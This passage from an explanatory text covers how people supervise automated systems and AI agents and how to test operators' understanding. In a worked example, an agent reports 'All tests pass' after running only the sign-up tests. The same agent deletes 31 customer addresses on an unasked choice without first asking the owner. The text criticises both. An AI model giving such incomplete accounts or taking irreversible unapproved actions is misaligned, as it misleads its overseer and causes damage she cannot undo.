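A shorter summary raises the number. If it cuts the interaction time from 2 minutes to 1, the fan-out rises from 6 to 11. But if the summary leaves out a problem, the user has to deal with it later, and that time belongs in the calculation too. Suppose each hidden problem takes 15 minutes to sort out. The fuller report hides one in 5% of cases and the shorter one in 20%:

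| | Fuller report | Shorter report |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each check | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| Average time spent later on hidden problems | 0.75 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Total interaction time | 2.75 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Fan-out without hidden problems | 6 | 11 |
| Fan-out with hidden problems | 4.6 | 3.5 |

With the shorter report, she can now supervise fewer agents. The figures are invented and leave out problems she never discovers or cannot repair.

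Reports can improve without getting longer. When Xu and colleagues had models rewrite the agents' reports at the same length, using the full record, readers scored about 8 points higher. Readers given a structured summary less than half as long as the original reports scored only 7 points lower. Agents could therefore use the same space better, for example by replacing general claims of success with test results.

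### Rewriting a completion report

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to remove duplicate customer records and to fix the sign-up form that creates them. The agent finishes with this message:

> I've fixed the sign-up form and cleaned up the duplicate customers. All tests pass, so everything is working now.

A better report would separate what the agent did from what it checked, and show where each statement comes from:

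| | Report | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Done | The sign-up form now rejects an email address that is already in use (2 files changed). Merged 212 of 221 duplicate records in the live database. | Changed files, database log; the description of the form is the agent's |
| Checked | All 48 sign-up tests passed after the last change. Did not run the other 310 tests or try the form in a browser. | Test log, command log |
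| Failed | Could not merge 9 duplicates. Both copies have unpaid orders. | Database log |
| Remaining | Decide which copy to keep for those 9. For 31 customers with two different addresses, I kept the newer address. You had not told me which to keep. | Agent |
| Cannot be undone | The merge deleted 212 records, including the 31 older addresses. Restoring last night's backup would bring them back but erase today's orders. | Database log, backup log |

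The statement in the first message is true but misleading, because "all tests" meant only the sign-up tests. The new report gives how many tests the agent ran and how many it didn't, so the owner can decide whether to run the rest.

The surrounding software can fill in much of this table without relying on the agent. It can record which files changed, which tests ran and whether they ran before or after the last change. If no test ran, it can write that in the "checked" row, whatever the agent reports. The agent has to supply the reasons and assumptions, and the owner should read these parts most sceptically.

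She can read the whole table in about a minute. If she has several agents to supervise, she could start with the last two rows, which contain the decisions she has to make and the damage she may have to repair.

Even a good report can come too late, as with the 31 addresses. By the time the owner learns that the agent kept the newer addresses, it has already deleted the older ones. The agent should have asked her which to keep before the merge, or saved a copy of the records first.

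## Testing whether operators understand the system

The shop owner may find the longer report clearer, but she might still miss the 31 deleted addresses. To find out, the designers would have to give the report to several shop owners, ask them what the agent did and what they cannot undo, and see what they do next. Cockpit displays, warnings and training need the same kind of test.

### Setting up the test

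Participants should resemble the people who will do the job, including those who have just finished training. Designers are poor substitutes because they know the system too well, and students may not know enough about ships or aircraft. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) also recommends allowing for stress, workload and fatigue. A test for a ship's remote operators should therefore include some who have already spent an hour monitoring the ship with little happening.

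Participants also need to face rare and misleading situations, because almost any display looks adequate while the system is working normally. Sarter and Woods based their simulated flight on pilots' reports, but a new system has no such reports. Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues (2024), in *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, identified such situations for an air traffic control tower by drawing a step-by-step diagram of what the controller and the software do, and asking what could go wrong. The software, called ISA, recommends the order in which aircraft should use a single runway. In one scenario, the link between ISA and the controller's screen fails, so the screen keeps showing an old sequence. In another, aircraft from a flying school arrive unannounced, and ISA leaves them out of the sequence. They also considered what happens if ISA changes the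 order just as one controller takes over from another.

A human factors specialist does each analysis with the designer, an AI developer and at least one controller who has tried a mock-up. It typically takes one to five days, so a team can do it before the design is finished.

For the autonomous cargo ship, a small set of situations might look like this:

| Situation | Question to the operator | Correct action |
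|---|---|---|
| The camera picture freezes on a calm sea | How old is this picture? | Slow the ship and check the link |
| The ship fails to detect a fishing boat that the camera shows | Which vessels has the ship taken into account? | Take over in time to avoid the boat |
| The ship leaves its fallback controller and speeds up | Why is it speeding up, and what will it do next? | Let it continue |
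| The ship plans an unusual but safe turn | How close will it come to the other vessel? | Let it continue |

Without the last two situations, an operator who took over at every opportunity would get a perfect score.

The test needs to score understanding and action separately. An operator may take over from the system for the wrong reason, and would then fail in a slightly different situation. She may also understand the danger but press the wrong button, and a clearer chart will not help her with that. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between situation awareness and task performance, so neither score can replace the other.

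Designers should write down the pass criterion before the first session, or they will be tempted to explain failures away. The criterion might be that every operator must notice the fishing boat in time and that no more than two in 20 may interrupt the safe turn. When ISA changes the sequence, arrows appear on the controller's screen. The ISA review team judged that the display made such changes clear, but noted that some participants in the first trial had missed the arrows. It suggested that the arrows might need to be more visible. That is sensible, but without a criterion set in advance, nobody could say whether the display had passed.

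### Asking operators what they know

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) found 38 tools for measuring situation awareness in 14 earlier reviews, but little evidence on how well most of them work. The tool with the most evidence is the *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique* (SAGAT), which Endsley developed. In a SAGAT test, the researcher stops a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks the operator about the situation. Because the researcher knows the correct answers, the score does not depend on anyone's opinion.

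Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, used this method with 31 people running a simplified aircraft simulation. One task was to keep fuel tanks at the right level by switching pumps on and off. To test perception, the researchers might ask whether a particular pump was on. To test comprehension, they might ask whether the fuel level in a tank was rising or falling, which depends on several pumps. To test prediction, they might ask whether the level would fall below its limit in the next 30 seconds.

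At each pause, participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each of these levels. Someone guessing would get at least five out of six right about 11% of the time, so the score for one level at one pause means little. The researchers paused the 24-minute simulation twelve times, which gave them 216 answers per person. But they drew the questions from a bank of 91, so each question came up more than twice on average, and participants could have learned what to watch.

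Moens and colleagues recommend SAGAT as the best current practice. They report that it detected differences in 85.5% of studies, or 94% when researchers used it as intended. These figures probably overstate how often it detects differences, because researchers are more likely to publish a study that finds one. The figures also don't measure whether the questions covered what operators need to know for a particular job.

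Blanking the screens makes the test partly a test of memory. An operator who knows where to find the ship's speed has no reason to memorise it, and may be safe without doing so. With the *Situation Present Assessment Method* (SPAM), the researcher avoids this problem by asking questions while the task continues and the displays stay visible. The researcher first asks whether the operator is ready, then times the answer. A quick answer suggests that the operator knew the information or knew where to find it.

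SPAM has a different weakness, because its questions add to the operator's work. If she is busy she may put them off, so the researcher learns least about the most important moments. A slow answer may also mean she was dealing with something else. In both methods, the questions can show the operator what is important, as Sarter and Woods complained about SAGAT, so a question about the age of the camera picture should come after she has been tested with the frozen picture.

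According to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, SAGAT is more sensitive when researchers ask the questions at random times rather than at the end. The method is hard to use on real roads because researchers can't stop the traffic.

### Predictions and planted faults

A simpler test is to ask the operator what the system will do next. The researcher pauses the simulation before the ship turns, asks the operator to sketch its track for the next few minutes, then resumes the simulation and compares the two tracks. This directly tests the operator's mental model, provided the situations are hard enough. Anyone can predict that a ship on a straight course in open water will keep going straight. The useful situations are those where a plausible but wrong belief, such as that the ship will stay slow until someone commands it to speed up, leads to a wrong prediction.

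A software agent may respond differently each time, so researchers have to run it many times and check whether the operator can name the actions it is likely to take and those its permissions rule out. Marking the operator against a single run would penalise them for the agent's randomness.

Planting a fault tests whether the operator notices a problem without being prompted. For example, the researcher removes a fishing boat from a ship's list of detected objects, leaves it in the camera picture, and records how long the operator takes to report the omission. This is closer to real supervision than answering questions is. However, people in an experiment expect something to go wrong, and once they have found one fault they look for the next. The first fault is therefore the most informative, and researchers should report its result separately. They should also run some sessions with no fault,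 so that they can count false alarms.

The researcher should also ask the operator what she thinks is happening, because she can find a fault without understanding it. For example, she might notice that the boat is missing but assume that the ship will detect it as it gets closer.

### Measuring the body

Questions and planted faults work well in a simulator, but operators cannot stop real operations to answer questions. Smith and colleagues tried to estimate awareness without asking any, using six kinds of wearable sensor to record participants' brain activity, eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and sweating. They then used the recordings to predict each person's SAGAT score.

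Smith and colleagues rated the predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming that everybody scores the average. The result was 0.36 for the total score, 0.26 for prediction, 0.14 for perception and 0.00 for comprehension. They conclude that the signals were useful at every level, because their models did better than models trained on shuffled scores. For comprehension, that only means that the shuffled models did worse than assuming the average. A manufacturer could not use these sensors to establish that an operator understands a system, and a device that adjusts a display based on such weak estimates would often adjust it wrongly.

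### Why trust and satisfaction are not enough

Questionnaires are much easier to run than any of these tests. In the *Situation Awareness Rating Technique*, for example, operators rate their own awareness after the task. But an operator who missed the fishing boat does not know she missed it, so her rating will not reflect the mistake.

A satisfaction rating shows whether people like the display, but in Wright's convoy experiment, participants made the fewest mistakes with the display they rated least usable. Trust ratings are even harder to interpret, because a high score is good only if the system is reliable enough to justify it. Two operators could both give the ship six out of seven for trust, even though one knows that it can miss small boats and checks the camera for them, while the other believes that it detects everything.

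Ratings are still worth collecting, but they should not be part of the pass criterion for understanding. Operators may switch off a display they hate, and a sudden drop in trust after an update may point to an unreported problem.

### Better judgement or more agreement

Even a test of operators' decisions can mislead if it reports only the share that were correct. In an invented example, a company compares two displays, each with 400 recommendations, of which 300 are correct.

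| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 240 of 300 (80%) | 270 of 300 (90%) |
| Wrong advice accepted | 40 of 100 (40%) | 55 of 100 (55%) |
| Right decisions | 300 of 400 (75%) | 315 of 400 (78.75%) |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.09 | 1.16 |
| Bias (c) | −0.29 | −0.70 |

With the new display, operators make 15 more correct decisions but also accept more wrong advice. *Signal detection theory* separates two possible causes: a better ability to tell good advice from bad and a greater willingness to accept any advice.

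The theory assumes that advice varies in how convincing it looks, and that correct advice looks more convincing on average than wrong advice. The operator accepts any advice that passes her threshold. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the averages for correct and wrong advice on this scale, measured in standard deviations. To calculate it, the analyst uses the normal distribution to convert each acceptance rate into a number of standard deviations, then subtracts the number for wrong advice from the number for correct advice. For the old display, 80% becomes 0.84 and 40% becomes −0.25, so d′ is 1.09. The *bias*, c, is the average of the two numbers with its sign reversed. Zero means that the operator leans neither way, and a negative value means that she leans towards accepting.

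Sensitivity rises only from 1.09 to 1.16, while the bias towards agreeing more than doubles. Operators could have got almost the same result with the old display by lowering their threshold for accepting advice. If they had accepted 90% of the correct advice that way, they would have accepted about 57% of the wrong advice, compared with 55% on the new display.

With the new display, operators reject 30 fewer good recommendations but accept 15 more bad ones. If accepting a bad recommendation does more than twice as much harm as rejecting a good one, the company should keep the old display. If fewer than 60% of the recommendations were right, the new display would reduce the number of right decisions.

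By contrast, the fullest display in Mercado's experiment with uncrewed vehicles produced a real improvement. By the same calculation, it raised d′ from about 0.8 to 2.1, although these values are approximate because they come from group averages.

### What a small test can prove

Suppose 20 operators take the fishing boat test and all of them notice the boat in time. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − *p*)²⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 14%. Even this result therefore lets the company be 95% confident only that fewer than about one operator in seven would miss the boat.

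| Operators tested, with no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If one of the 20 fails, the limit rises to about 22%. An operator who misunderstands the chart will probably misunderstand it every time, so testing 20 operators ten times each is not equivalent to testing 200 operators.

Comparisons between displays are just as uncertain. Suppose 18 of 20 operators pass with one display and 14 of 20 with another. If the displays were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time.

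Small tests are much better at finding problems than at proving their absence. If a misunderstanding affects one operator in ten, a test of 20 operators has an 88% chance of finding it. A sensible team therefore runs several small tests during design, fixes the problems found in each, and saves the large test for the few failures that could kill someone. If the team cannot recruit the 299 operators needed for the large test, it needs another safeguard, such as making a ship slow down whenever its camera and radar give conflicting readings.

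### Labels or explanations

Some safety researchers doubt that the things these tests are meant to measure exist in any useful sense. In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that terms such as "situation awareness" and "complacency" label a problem without explaining it. For example, an investigator might write that a crew crashed because it lost situation awareness, when the only evidence of that loss is the crash itself. The explanation is circular, and no evidence could prove it wrong. Dekker and Hollnagel also objected that such terms replace one large, vague concept with another instead of breaking it down into parts that somebody can observe. Because the terms are so broad, people apply them to situations far from the ones researchers have studied.

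Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008) that a large body of experiments supports these concepts. Researchers measure awareness separately from performance, so experiments can disprove predictions about how the two are related. An operator may know little about the situation and still do well until the automation fails. They defended the concept of complacency in the same way. Researchers can compare how often people check an automated system with how often they should, and experiments have shown when people check less. In Parasuraman's earlier work, people missed more failures of a consistently reliable system than of one whose reliability varied, but only when they had other tasks at the same time.

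The reply is convincing about experiments, where a SAGAT score is not circular because the researcher obtains it before anything goes wrong. It is less convincing about accident reports, because nobody questioned the crew before the crash. The critics also have some support from Moens and colleagues, who say situation awareness has no universally accepted definition and quote an earlier description of it as "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities".

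Designers can take the objection seriously and still use the measures. Saying that the Asiana crew "lost mode awareness" suggests no particular remedy, but if we know that the pilot believed the autothrottle would resume controlling speed, a designer can change the logic and an instructor can correct the belief. Test reports should be equally specific. Knowing that average awareness dropped from 72% to 65% is much less useful to a designer than knowing that nine of 20 operators thought the frozen picture was live.

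### Guidance from the US Defense Department

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) governs operational tests of autonomous and AI-enabled military systems. Testers must evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it goes outside its expected performance limits. They must also evaluate whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm, and whether the instructions are good enough. These requirements separate understanding from action, much as described above, but the manual sets no pass mark for either, so each programme has to choose its own.

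The 2025 guidebook adapts the test to the operator's role. If she approves each action, testers should focus on whether the interface lets her make informed decisions. If she only supervises, they should check whether the system detects anomalies and alerts her, and whether she responds effectively. These checks leave out anomalies the system misses, such as the unseen fishing boat. The manual's requirement about unexpected behaviour covers those better.

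The Department of Defense's guidebook *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) recommends early testing of how people work with the system, including whether their trust in it is well calibrated, to avoid costly rework. The Department admits in the guidebook that its measures for teams of people and autonomous systems are not yet comprehensive or mature, and that its methods assume people respond predictably, which they may not do under stress.

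None of this helps much with software agents. The manual does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, and the 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems excludes business systems and decision aids that do not act physically. A civilian standard, the *Proposed Standard* from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), may eventually fill part of the gap. It outlines guidance on testing human-AI systems throughout their life, with sections on types of error and on the conditions a system is designed for.

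### Testing again after an update

An update to the system can invalidate earlier tests of whether operators understand it. Engineers can rerun software tests automatically after every change, and the guidebook recommends including tests of how the system handles failures. A test with 20 operators can't be automated, so the company has to decide in advance which changes require a new one. The Department of Defense's manual requires programmes to set criteria for further testing once a system is in service, and to monitor the system for changes in design or environment. The manual's examples of changes that may require a new evaluation include new sensors and new sources of data.

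For the cargo ship, the company could repeat the prediction test if an update changes when the ship alters course, changes mode or signals for help. A faster route calculation that produces the same tracks would not require a retest. If a software test shows that the ship now turns later, the company should repeat the prediction test before the update reaches the control centre.

A test of a new version needs both operators who know the old version and newcomers. Operators who know the old version may expect the old behaviour, so a test with newcomers alone could miss the worst confusion. Newcomers are needed too, because people who took part in the last test remember the missing boat. The manual requires testers to keep some test data from the developers, so that the developers cannot tune the system to it. It makes sense to withhold scenarios too, because a designer who knows that the test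 includes a frozen camera picture may fix that picture and overlook a frozen radar.

### Learning from surprises in service

No test will include every situation, so operators need a quick way to report a surprise. They could press a button that saves the last few minutes of data, then answer the question "What did you expect?" This would take seconds and would record what the operator believed as well as what happened. The company should also look for surprises that nobody reports. An operator may have misread the ship's plan if they take over and hand control back 20 seconds later, or if they cancel the same manoeuvre three times.

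Such events should be counted as a rate, such as the number per hour of operation. If the rate of takeovers falls by half after an update, the ship may have improved, or the operators may have stopped checking it. The company can tell which by reviewing a random sample of the manoeuvres that operators allowed and counting how many they should have stopped. Somebody also has to be responsible for reading the data, since Ford did not learn of either BlueCruise crash from its own data.

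When a surprise is dangerous, the company may have to act before it understands the cause. Under the manual, testers must support ways of alerting people automatically, disengaging the system, or returning to an earlier version or a safer mode. Going back changes the system's behaviour again, so operators need to know before their next watch which version they will be supervising.

Each confirmed surprise should then become a scenario in the next test. If an operator reports that the ship turned towards a ferry after she returned control, the company can recreate the situation in the simulator, pause it just before the turn, and ask other operators what the ship will do. If most of them are wrong too, retraining the operator who reported the turn will not solve the problem.
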